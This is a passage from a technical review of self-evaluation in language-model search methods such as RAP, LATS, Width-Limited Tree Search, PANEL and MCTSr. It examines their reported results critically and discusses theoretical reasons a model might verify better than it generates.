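Self-evaluation added six points when the search had one round but only 0.3 points after ten rounds, a difference far too small to detect with 300 problems. It seems to have been useful mainly as a first guess about where to search. Confidence contributed more in longer searches, and it needs no judging prompt because it is self-consistency applied to a single step.

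RAP's most striking result provides even less evidence about self-evaluation, which was not part of the main experiment. On Blocksworld problems that needed up to six moves, RAP solved 64% on average, while a chain of thought from the same model failed almost completely. However, the RAP program offered the search only legal moves and rewarded predicted arrangements that were closer to the goal. When Hao and colleagues tested the rewards separately, RAP solved 14% with self-evaluation alone, 21% with the goal rule and 46% with likelihood. It solved 88% with likelihood and the goal rule together, and 91% when self-evaluation was added.

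Hao and colleagues suggest that likelihood works well for short, formulaic steps like "pick up the orange block", but that in free prose it also reflects unimportant word choices. They expect self-evaluation to help where a mistake is easier to notice afterwards than to avoid. Judging a move in Blocksworld is not such a case, because the model has to look several moves ahead to tell whether the move is good.

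Self-evaluation had a fairer test on PrOntoQA, where it was the only reward, although the judging prompt included a few labelled examples. In these logic problems, the model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. RAP answered 94.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 89.8% for self-consistency. It also produced a fully correct proof for 78.8% of them, compared with 64.8% for a single chain of thought.

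### Scoring a step after the environment responds

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaces RAP's predictions with real responses from an environment. Its value for a new state is

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1−λ) · SC(s)

To produce the LM score, the model writes an analysis of the attempt so far and ends it with a whole number from 1 to 10, which the program rescales. SC is a self-consistency score, which is higher when the generator repeatedly proposes the same action from the same state. If the model gives a state 8 out of 10, LM is 0.8, and if three of five proposals were the same action, SC is 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the state's value is the average of the two, 0.7. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24, and to 0.8 for programming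 and online shopping.

The environment contributes a lot in the experiments on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from more than one Wikipedia article. When the generator searches for an article, the environment returns its opening sentences, which the critic can use to judge the attempt. When the generator gives a final answer, the environment reports whether it is correct. If it is, the program stops. Otherwise, the program lowers the values along the path, and the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The program then adds the failed attempt and the reflection to later prompts for both the generator and the critic.

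With GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% of 100 questions correctly. Without the model's score, it answered 37% correctly, about the same as the 38% from repeated attempts with no search. Both versions received feedback on whether their final answers were correct, so that feedback alone can't explain the 26-point difference. But the critic's prompts included earlier failures, so the critic could give a state a lower score simply because that state was leading to an answer the environment had already rejected.

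The self-consistency term had a much smaller effect. On 50 Game of 24 puzzles, removing it lowered the success rate from 44% to 40%, a difference of two puzzles.

For programming, Zhou and colleagues had the model write tests, then ran its programs against them. The feedback came from running real code, although the tests themselves could be wrong. Their method, LATS, solved 83.8% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, while RAP, which saw no test results, solved 63.1%. Each step was a whole program, so the feedback was closer to scoring a final answer than scoring one step towards it.

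### Signed verdicts and a limit on width

All three methods date from 2023, and newer models have long since replaced the ones in those experiments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, tested self-judgement with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. In their method, Width-Limited Tree Search, a step is a block of 512 tokens, or 128 for code. The judging prompt asks whether all the reasoning so far is correct, tells the model not to continue the solution, and requires a final "Yes" or "No". If p is the probability of the word that the model writes, the score is

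+p for "Yes" and −p for "No"

A confident "Yes" scores close to +1 and a confident "No" close to −1. If the model is unsure, the score depends heavily on which word it happens to write. For example, if it would write "Yes" with probability 0.6, sampling gives +0.6 in 60% of cases and −0.4 in the other 40%, for an average of 0.2. In general, a probability y of "Yes" gives an average score of 2y − 1, so the average preserves the information in the probability, but a single score can be far off. This may rarely matter here, because the model writes out its checks before the verdict, and by then p is likely to be near 1.

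The search adds one step at a time. Each state's value is the average of its own score and the scores of all the states below it, and the program extends the state with the highest value. To avoid using its whole budget near the start, the program limits the search's width to W unfinished states at each depth. Once a depth is full, the program stops extending states above that depth.

Suppose W is two, and the first two steps, X and Y, score 0.9 and 0.7. The program extends X, and the new state scores −0.8. X's average falls to 0.05, so the program backtracks to Y and extends it. The second depth now holds two states and is full, so the program can no longer return to X or Y. It must continue from one of their successors, and the bad successor of X occupies one of the two places. Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that poor states can take up space before there is enough evidence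 against them.

The basic search generates at most W · D + N states, where D is the maximum number of steps and N is the target number of finished solutions. An unrestricted tree, by contrast, can grow exponentially with depth. After finishing a solution, the program can optionally delete the other unfinished states that share that solution's first step, which makes room for different approaches. It can also be set to stop early when two finished solutions agree on the answer.

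The table shows average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on logic puzzles and programming problems. Every method except single sampling produced up to 16 finished solutions and used the same model as critic. Token counts are in thousands per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 24.9% | not given | 31.5% | not given |
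| Best-of-N | 30.7% | 39.3 | 38.8% | 36.4 |
| Beam search | 34.4% | 49.3 | 40.7% | 47.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 35.0% | 110.5 | 41.2% | 115.4 |
| Width-Limited Tree Search | 38.4% | 32.9 | 45.7% | 29.7 |

In Xu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-14B, variety among the solutions seems to have mattered more than the ability to backtrack, although they credit most of their search's advantage to combining backtracking with a limit on width. Without its two optional features, deleting related states and stopping early, the search scored 41.7% with 20,900 tokens. A smaller beam search scored 41.3% with 20,800, so backtracking made almost no difference at that budget. Deleting related states raised the score to 44.9% but doubled the tokens. Adding early stopping then reduced token use and raised the score to 45.7%.

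The token counts cover only the generator. They understate the total for methods that judge often, because the critic writes out its reasoning for every verdict. On the 2024 AIME problems, Width-Limited Tree Search with Qwen3-8B generated 42,900 tokens per problem. At 512 tokens a step, that is at least 84 steps, each with its own verdict, while best-of-N needs only 16 verdicts. The table shows the tree search using fewer tokens than best-of-N, but if each verdict took 2,000 tokens (an invented but plausible figure), the tree search would use more in total, about 211,000 compared with 92,000.

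Xu and colleagues also gave the critic an advantage over the generator by turning on Qwen3's thinking mode only for the critic, because they considered an accurate critic essential. In thinking mode, Qwen3 reasons at length before responding, while in non-thinking mode it responds directly. Both modes belong to the same model, and the software switches thinking off by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The modes differ enough in ability that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares each with a different set of competing models.

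So the generator and critic share their parameters, but the critic thinks for longer. This still counts as self-feedback, since no outside information enters the search. But the model might do better to use its thinking mode to solve the problem in the first place. In *x1* (2026), Qwen3-14B averaged 19.3% without thinking and 29.2% with it on AIME problems in ten languages. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, search raised the same model's score from 28.3% to 46.0% on AIME 2024 and from 25.1% to 35.3% on AIME 2025. The test sets and settings differ, so these results are not directly comparable, but thinking alone might account for a good part of the gains from search. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with a solver that had thinking turned on.

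A weaker model gained much less from judging its own steps. On an easier set of mathematics and programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.6% with a single answer. Width-Limited Tree Search raised this to 62.4% when a separately trained process reward model was the critic, but only to 45.1% when Llama was. Both searches used the same generator and procedure, so the difference comes from the critic. Best-of-N with Llama as its own critic scored only 40.2%.

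### What the scores mean

The ambiguity over what makes a step "correct" carries over to these scores. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) defines a step's reward as the probability that the step is correct, given what came before it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. Researchers call both kinds of model "process reward models", as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out.

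A correct step doesn't always lead towards the answer. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the steps 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 are both correct arithmetic, but only the first leaves numbers that can make 24. A perfect judge of correctness would give both steps the same top score, which wouldn't help in choosing between them. An incorrect step can also leave a state that leads to the correct answer. A critic that rejected the steps Jia and Mu corrupted in grade-school problems would judge those steps correctly, but it would discard states that nearly always led to the correct answer.

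Unlike the correctness of a step, the chance of success also depends on the generator that continues the solution. If the generator reaches 24 from a solvable state 70% of the time, that state has a success probability of 0.7. A better generator raises this probability even though the state hasn't changed.

A score can also be purely relative, comparing a step only with its siblings, the alternative steps proposed from the same state. Votes in Tree of Thoughts work this way. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) trains a critic to rank steps by their chance of success. A ranking can identify the best of five proposals, but it can't show whether all five are bad, because one always comes first.

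*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the change in score between the end of the previous step and the end of the current one to judge whether the current step is correct. If the score estimates the chance of success, a sharp drop suggests a mistake. The change is more informative than the score itself, since a good step in a nearly hopeless state still leaves a low score.

The methods in this section mix these meanings. Xie and colleagues ask whether the latest step is correct, but their example verdicts use the word inconsistently. In one example, a solution wrongly adds a single shipping charge to the price of every CD. The next step divides correctly by that wrong price but is labelled "incorrect". The step after that carries the wrong result into the final answer but is labelled "correct". The method then multiplies the critic's score by the generator's probability,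 which measures a fourth quantity, how likely the text is.

LATS is similarly ambiguous about what its score measures. Under its question-answering prompt, the critic can count an unfinished attempt as correct if everything so far is correct, but Zhou and colleagues elsewhere describe the same score as expected future reward. As the search continues, the program averages in the results of finished attempts, so a state's value starts closer to correctness so far and moves towards the chance of success. Hao and colleagues' question about helpfulness is closer to the chance of success from the start, but Q still measures how much the model approves of the later steps and how consistently it answers them, rather than how often they lead to the right answer.

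How consistent the scores must be depends on the search procedure. Beam search compares states at the same depth, so the scores only have to rank those states reliably. Depth-first search with a cutoff needs scores that mean the same thing everywhere, or it will reject good states in hard problems and keep bad ones in easy problems. If a search compares states at different depths and its critic estimates the probability that everything so far is correct, the scores favour shorter partial solutions, because that probability can only stay the same or fall as steps are added. Width-Limited Tree Search uses such a critic, but its width limit partly offsets this bias by forcing the search to move on once it reaches the limit at a given depth.

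## Does a written critique guide search better than a score?

A score leaves out the reason for the judgement. If a step gets 0.3, the cause could be a wrong formula, a slip in arithmetic or just clumsy wording, and the search procedure treats all three alike. PANEL, which Li and colleagues introduced in March 2025, keeps the reason by having the model write a short critique of each proposed step and read the critiques before choosing a step.

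### How PANEL chooses a step

PANEL repeats three stages until it reaches an answer.

1. The generator proposes five next steps. One comes from greedy decoding and the rest from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so the list includes the model's most likely continuation and some variety.
2. The same model critiques each step separately. The prompt asks whether the latest step is correct and tells the model not to mark it down for being incomplete. If the step is wrong, the model briefly explains the main error. If it is correct, the model labels it "correct" and leaves the critique empty.
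3. The model reads the state, the five steps and their critiques, and picks one step to add.

The proposed steps are c1 to c5, and their critiques are q1 to q5. The rule for choosing a step differs from the usual one as follows, where Vφ is the score from a trained process reward model.

```
process reward model    choose the k with the highest  Vφ(s, ck)
PANEL                   draw k from  pθ(k | s, c1 ... c5, q1 ... q5)
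```

The first rule scores each step alone and then compares the numbers. PANEL puts everything into one prompt and has the model judge which step is best. Li and colleagues also describe PANEL as maximising a utility U that measures how favourable the critiques are, but the program never computes U, which stands for whatever preferences the model already has.

Because PANEL produces no numbers, it can't compare states at different depths or backtrack to an earlier one. It works like a beam search with a beam width of one, so a bad first choice stays in the solution.

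### What the words add

In this example, the problem is to find the acceleration of a 3 kg block pulled along a floor by a 12 N force against 6 N of friction. The answer is 2 m/s². The table shows four possible first steps, with invented scores and critiques.

| Proposed step | Score | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration = 12 ÷ 3 = 4 m/s² | 0.3 | Newton's second law needs the net force. This leaves out friction. |
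| Net force = 12 + 6 = 18 N | 0.3 | Friction opposes the motion, so subtract it. |
| Net force = 12 − 6 = 6 N | 0.8 | (empty) |
| Weight = 3 × 9.8 = 29.4 N | 0.8 | (empty) |

The model can check a critique before acting on it. If the critic had wrongly objected that the third step needs a coefficient of friction, the model could reread the problem, find that friction is given as 6 N, and ignore the objection. A mistaken score of 0.3 would come with no reason for the model to check. A critique can also apply to more than one step. The first critique counts against any other proposal that leaves out friction, even one the critic approved.

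The last two steps are both correct, so both critiques are empty, even though knowing the weight doesn't help solve the problem. The critiques therefore don't help the model choose between these steps, whereas a process reward model trained to predict success might give the weight step a lower score. If all five proposals had left out friction, accurate critiques would not have produced the right step, because PANEL can only select from the proposals.

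### The results

Li and colleagues tested two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 45 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, which experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote to be difficult. In answer-level self-evaluation, the model reads five complete solutions and picks one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

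| Method | 8B, AIME | 8B, GPQA | 70B, AIME | 70B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 0.0 | 25.8 | 22.2 | 51.0 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 2.2 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 51.5 |
| Answer-level self-evaluation | 2.2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 52.0 |
| Answer-level, with critiques | 8.9 | 32.5 | 22.2 | 52.5 |
| Step-level self-evaluation | 4.4 | 33.3 | 17.8 | 51.5 |
| PANEL | 4.4 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 54.5 |

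With the 70B model, adding critiques to step-level self-evaluation raised the number of problems solved from 8 to 11 on AIME and from 102 to 108 on GPQA. Self-consistency also solved 11 AIME problems, without critiques and with far less computation. With the 8B model, step-level self-evaluation solved two AIME problems with or without critiques, but at the answer level, critiques raised the count from one to four.

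The largest gain was the 8B model's 11 additional correct answers on GPQA, and even that could be chance. A gain of 11 is significant at the usual 5% level only if there were no more than about 31 questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. The two methods chose different first steps on 66.2% of the questions, so there were probably more than 31. The 8B model's single solutions also scored about the same as random guessing among four options, so luck probably decided many of the answers.

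Repeated attempts at the AIME problems give somewhat better evidence for critiques. With four attempts per problem, the 8B model's coverage was 17.1% with critiques and 14.0% without. With eight attempts, critiques raised the 70B model's coverage by 5.9 points to 40.3%. But coverage does not measure whether the model could tell which attempt was right.

Li and colleagues conclude that critiques mainly influence the early steps. For the 8B model on AIME, they report that choices with and without critiques differed 62.2% of the time at the first step, 31.1% at the second and 6.7% at the third. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that each problem is counted only once, at the first step where the choices differ. If so, 14 of the 17 problems with the same first choice (82%) had a different second choice, and the decline doesn't mean that critiques lose influence. Frequent differences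 are also weak evidence that critiques are useful, since two random picks from five steps would differ 80% of the time.

### Did PANEL beat scalar rewards?

In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim that PANEL outperforms "traditional scalar reward-based methods", which they describe as using scores from process reward models. However, their baselines are self-consistency and other ways for the same model to judge its own work, and none includes a trained process reward model.

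Even the step-level baseline may not use scores, because Li and colleagues describe it in two ways. They first describe it as the method of Xie and colleagues, which scores steps by the probability of a verdict and runs a beam search. If so, PANEL differs from the baseline in much more than the critique. They later describe it as PANEL without critiques, in which case the model would choose among five steps and the experiment would compare critiques with no feedback at all.

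A trained model could well have been a stronger competitor. In the tests of Width-Limited Tree Search, the same 8B Llama model gained far more from a process reward model than from its own judgements. Those tests used mathematics and programming problems, but the advantage might be smaller in chemistry or biology, where step labels are scarce.

It is also unclear whether PANEL's explanations improve accuracy. One test would be to delete them and show the model only "correct" or "incorrect" beside each step. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from the labels, which amount to a score with two values. A second test would be to ask the critic for the explanation before the label. PANEL's format puts the label first, so writing the explanation can't make the label more accurate unless the model reasons before filling in the format. Reversing the order might improve the labels.

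### Would a larger critic help?

Li and colleagues also kept the 8B model as generator and had the 70B model write the critiques. At answer level, this slightly raised scores on AIME, from 8.9% to 11.1% (one problem), and on GPQA, from 32.5% to 35.4%. At step level, AIME stayed at 4.4%, but GPQA fell from 38.9% to 32.3%, or from 77 questions to 64. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's own critiques guide its steps better.

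Surprisingly, using the 70B model's critiques led to a slightly lower score than the 33.3% achieved without critiques. Further experiments could distinguish between several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | A test |
|---|---|
| The 13-question difference is chance. | Repeat both searches several times with new random draws. |
| The 8B model still makes the choice, and it can't make good use of a stronger model's objections. | Let the 70B model choose, with the same steps and critiques. |
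| The 70B critic approves correct steps that the 8B model can't build on. | Have the 8B model finish the solution many times from each chosen step, and compare the success rates. |
| The 70B critic more often rejects all five steps or passes all five, which gives the 8B model little to go on. | Count these cases for each critic. |

Repeating the searches should come first, since the other explanations are needed only if the difference persists. The second explanation would also have to account for why the 8B model seemed to make some use of the larger model's critiques in the answer-level results.

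### Using the critique to rewrite the answer

A critique noting that friction is missing nearly specifies what the model should write next, but PANEL can't use the critique that way. In other methods, the model rewrites its answer in response to the critique.

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of feedback on questions that a 7B model had failed in all four attempts, even after reinforcement learning. The model corrected its solutions to 7.05% of the questions when told only that they were incorrect, 6.88% when also given the correct answer, and 55.37% when given a written, step-by-step critique. This is strong evidence that explanations can help a model revise, but the critiques came from a reward model, so they may have contained reasoning that the 7B model could not have produced itself.

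They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options for each. If the only feedback is that the whole solution is wrong, a solver may have to try on the order of S^L combinations. If the feedback identifies the first error, the solver can fix one step at a time, which takes at most about S · L attempts. With five options and four steps, that is 20 attempts instead of 625. An accurate score on every step would identify the first error just as well, so most of this saving does not require a written critique. A written critique can also suggest a correction, which could reduce the work to about one attempt per step.

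### A tree of complete answers

*Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines rewriting with tree search. Each node of the tree is a complete answer, and the root can be the model's first attempt or a placeholder such as "I don't know."

In each round, the program selects a promising answer from anywhere in the tree. The model critiques this answer and then uses the critique to write a new version, which becomes a child of the old one. The same model then scores the new version from −100 to 100. The method therefore uses critiques to guide the rewriting and scores to guide the search.

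The model's scores tended to bunch together, which made answers hard to rank. Zhang and colleagues therefore told it to grade harshly and never give full marks, and the program reduces any score above 95. It also scores the same answer several times and combines the results as

Q = ½ · (lowest score + average score)

If an answer gets scores of 60, 40 and −10, the average is 30 and the lowest is −10, so its Q, the average of those two numbers, is 10. After a rewrite, the program changes the old answer's Q to the average of its current Q and the highest Q among its rewrites. If the new version has a Q of 50, the old answer's Q rises to 30, which makes the program more likely to rewrite it again.

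With Llama 3 8B, eight rounds raised accuracy from 74.07% to 96.66% on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, and from 2.36% to 11.79% on 933 AIME problems. But the program's use of the answer key may explain much of these gains. According to the instructions for the released code in ecosyste.ms' *MCTSr* (2024), the program stops as soon as it reaches the correct answer, unless the user turns this check off. As with LATS, stopping this way can raise accuracy even if the model has no skill at judging its own work. Eight independent attempts at each AIME problem, each with a 2.36% chance of success, could solve up to about 17% of the problems, more than the reported 11.79%.

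*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same lead author, found much smaller gains. It used a similar tree search with Llama 3.1 8B and compared the model's own scores with those of a trained critic that judges pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after 8 and 16 rounds.

| Method | GSM8K, 8 rounds | GSM8K, 16 rounds | AIME 2024, 8 rounds | AIME 2024, 16 rounds |
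|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, no tree | 78.9 | 78.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Tree, model's own scores | 82.0 | 81.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Tree, trained critic | 95.0 | 96.1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

A single answer scored 76.6% on GSM8K and 6.7% (2 of 30 problems) on AIME 2024. The self-scored tree gained about five points on the easy GSM8K problems and nothing on the hard AIME ones, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

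The trained critic's advantage may be exaggerated. Its figures match the results the paper elsewhere labels "rm@8" and "rm@16". On rm@16, the same 8B model scored 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, above the 78.0% listed for OpenAI's much stronger o1. A question probably counts as solved under this measure if any of several answers is right. When the search instead chose its answer by majority vote, it scored 86.4% on GSM8K after eight rounds, using the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

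Training the critic may also make rewriting more worthwhile. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that repeated rounds of answering, critiquing and rewriting with a trained critic used computation more efficiently than generating three times as many answers in parallel. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) has one model alternate between reasoning and critique.

### What changes when a node is a full answer

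Wei and colleagues describe the change as looking for the best node instead of the best path. Every node is a complete answer, so the critic only has to judge whether that answer is right and doesn't have to distinguish a correct step from a promising one. This also makes scores at different depths easier to compare and lets the program stop at any time with an answer to return.

Acting on a critique takes more computation than acting on a score. If only the last of ten steps is wrong, a step-by-step search can go back one step, while a rewriting method generates all ten again and may introduce an error into the first nine. Zhang, Wu and colleagues blame flawed critiques for the poor results of repeated rewriting. Keeping earlier versions in a tree limits the damage, but only if the better versions score higher.

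In *SELT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of node. Each move adds a sentence to a partial solution in one mode and rewrites the whole response in the other. Llama 3.1 8B both generates and scores the answers. Before the model scores a new answer, the program groups earlier answers by wording and shows the model the best one from each group for comparison.

Wu and colleagues also changed two parts of the rule for selecting nodes. The first change treats a node's early scores with caution by mixing in the average for the whole tree, μ:

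value = (2μ + sum of the node's scores) / (2 + number of scores)

If the tree's average is 50 and a new node scores 90, its value is only 63. After four scores of 90, it rises to 77. The second change calculates the bonus for neglected nodes from the node's own visits instead of comparing them with its parent's. Oddly, a node with only one visit gets no bonus, because the bonus depends on the logarithm of the visit count, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

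The tests used 302 multiple-choice questions in algebra, physics and chemistry, with 100 search steps per question. A single chain of thought per question produced 183 correct answers. The table shows how many the search answered correctly when the model made the final choice between the two leading answers.

| Selection rule | Adding sentences | Rewriting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 175 | 187 |
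| First change only | 188 | 204 |
| Second change only | 163 | 188 |
| Both changes | 196 | 181 |

Adding sentences worked better than rewriting only under the selection rule with both changes, although Wu and colleagues conclude that adding sentences works better. Rewriting did better under the other three rules and produced the highest total. The selection rule mattered about as much as the size of a node, and in three of the eight versions the search did worse than a single chain of thought. Wu and colleagues did not compare SELT with self-consistency, so even the best version, which got 21 more correct answers than a single chain, might do no better than a simple vote.

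## Why might a model judge better than it generates?

A model's judgements can improve a search only if they use information that its first attempt did not. The same model generates and judges the steps for the same problem, so it isn't obvious where that information could come from.

### More computation without new evidence

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data can't add information about the data's source. Let W be a fact about the world, θ the model's parameters, x the problem and q the critique. The model computes q from θ and x, plus random draws that have nothing to do with W, so

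I(W; q) ≤ I(W; θ, x)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model never learned a compound's boiling point and can't derive it from what it did learn, no number of critiques will supply it.

But the inequality doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to determine its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them still takes work. Similarly, a single sample may not reveal something that the model's parameters imply. Huang and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge" and treat self-improvement as a way to extract it.

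A model may judge a step better than it writes one because a critic sees the finished step. When generating, the model writes from left to right and commits to the start of a step before it has written the end. If it begins with "The shoes cost $240 because", it has to continue with some justification for $240. A critic can do the multiplication behind that figure before giving a verdict.

A verdict is also shorter than an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model gives a verdict by choosing among a few tokens, whereas errors can accumulate over the sequence of tokens in an answer. For example, recognising a five-token name takes one decision, but writing it requires getting all five tokens right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.8, it writes the whole name correctly only 33% of the time.

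Finally, the critic can use extra computation to check steps. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models grade the steps of proofs for olympiad problems. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. Longer reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 61.5 to 74.6, but majority votes over as many as 16 quick judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Longer reasoning seems to have found errors that repeated quick judgements missed.

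### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Complexity theory offers a more general argument. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the hardest problems in NP, nobody knows a way to find solutions that quickly. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. With 20 points and three colours there are about 3.5 billion colourings, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections.

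Similar results hold for generating text. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that producing a string that satisfies a constraint can be NP-hard even when a program can quickly check any finished string. Huang and colleagues show that finding a language model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, even though computing the likelihood of a given response is easy.

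Checking is not always easier than generating. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that generation gets easier as the share of correct answers rises. For example, it is easy to write down two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of connections, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure can take much more work. Complexity results also describe how effort grows with problem size, so we can infer little from them about puzzles as small as the Game of 24.

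The argument also applies better to finished answers than to steps. It is easy to check whether the colours so far break a rule, but for hard networks, judging whether a partial colouring can be completed must be about as hard as the whole problem. If a critic could always judge this correctly, a program could easily colour the network by trying each colour on the next point, keeping one that the critic accepts, and moving on. Complexity theory therefore supports using a critic to check whether a step is valid, but a search often requires judging whether the step is promising.

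Even when a check is easy, a language model may not be able to carry it out. But a model can learn to judge solutions that it can't generate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to score proposed Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model scored routes on new networks almost perfectly but never generated a valid one. It had learned from labelled examples of right and wrong routes, though, so this doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same skill.

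### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into a measurement. Let f be the generator and g the critic. The true score u(x, y) is 1 if y is a correct answer to problem x and 0 otherwise, and J(f) is the generator's average true score. The critic gives each answer a score û, and a function w turns that score into a weight. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from reweighting the generator's answers:

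f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y))

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

The simplest weights are 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. In the first section's example, the critic accepted three of the four correct items and two of the six wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. With a filter like this, the gap is essentially the verifier gain that researchers have since measured across 37 models.

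For a single problem, a little algebra gives

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

In the example, this is (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20. The gap is positive only if the critic gives correct answers higher weights, on average, than wrong ones. A critic that accepts everything has a gap of zero, even if its verdicts are 90% accurate because the generator is right 90% of the time. The gap is also zero if the generator always gives the same answer.

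A strong generator leaves little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible, then average the results. In the example, the critic gained 20 of a possible 60 points, for a relative gap of 33%.

They tested base models from the open Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. The judgement came from the probability of the word "Correct", a written assessment with a score or verdict, or a knockout tournament in which the model compared answers in pairs.

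On mathematics problems, with written assessments scored from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation spent on pre-training. The absolute gap showed no such trend and was often modest. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with three kinds of check, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, because their gaps were zero or negative with nearly every method. One exception is the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, for which they list a gap of 3.4 points when it kept only the answers with the highest probability of "Correct".

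When they mixed models, stronger critics produced larger gaps and stronger generators smaller ones. Presumably a better generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

The kind of task mattered even more. The table compares factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset with 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Qwen-2 parameters | Facts, accuracy | Facts, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
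|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%. The smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a Sudoku grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudoku grids, so only the largest model can work out how to check a grid.

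They also trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had approved, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more accurate on single attempts but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large set of samples, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers. Some of the first round's improvement was only better formatting.

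A search doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't close the gap between judging and generating in this way. But the tournaments suggest a similar limit within a single search. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because a growing share of the surviving wrong answers were ones the model couldn't recognise as wrong.

### Recognising facts

Song and colleagues explain the result on factual questions by saying that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues, however, trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged recognition less than generation. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version,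 the models produced the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

Larger models showed the same pattern on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. If those judgements are independent, a model shown one correct and one altered score would accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the altered one 2.4% of the time. Comparing the accuracies directly somewhat exaggerates the advantage of judging over generating, because guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost none of the scores.

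These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' near-zero gap because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested wrong answers from outside the model, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model that has learned a false score may both write it and accept it. The ability to judge answers from elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that a model can catch its own factual errors. Extra reasoning left GPT-5.4's accuracy at producing and checking facts almost unchanged.

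### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues' explanation for self-improvement is sharpening. The model has a self-reward r, which is any score it can compute for its own responses, and sharpening shifts probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. A fully sharpened model would return

y* = argmax r(y | x)

The self-reward could be a written verdict, but the theory mostly uses the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. Ordinary generation can miss the model's most likely response because it chooses one token at a time.

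```
A  0.6    then four endings at 0.25 each    0.15 per response
B  0.4    then one ending at 0.90           0.36
```

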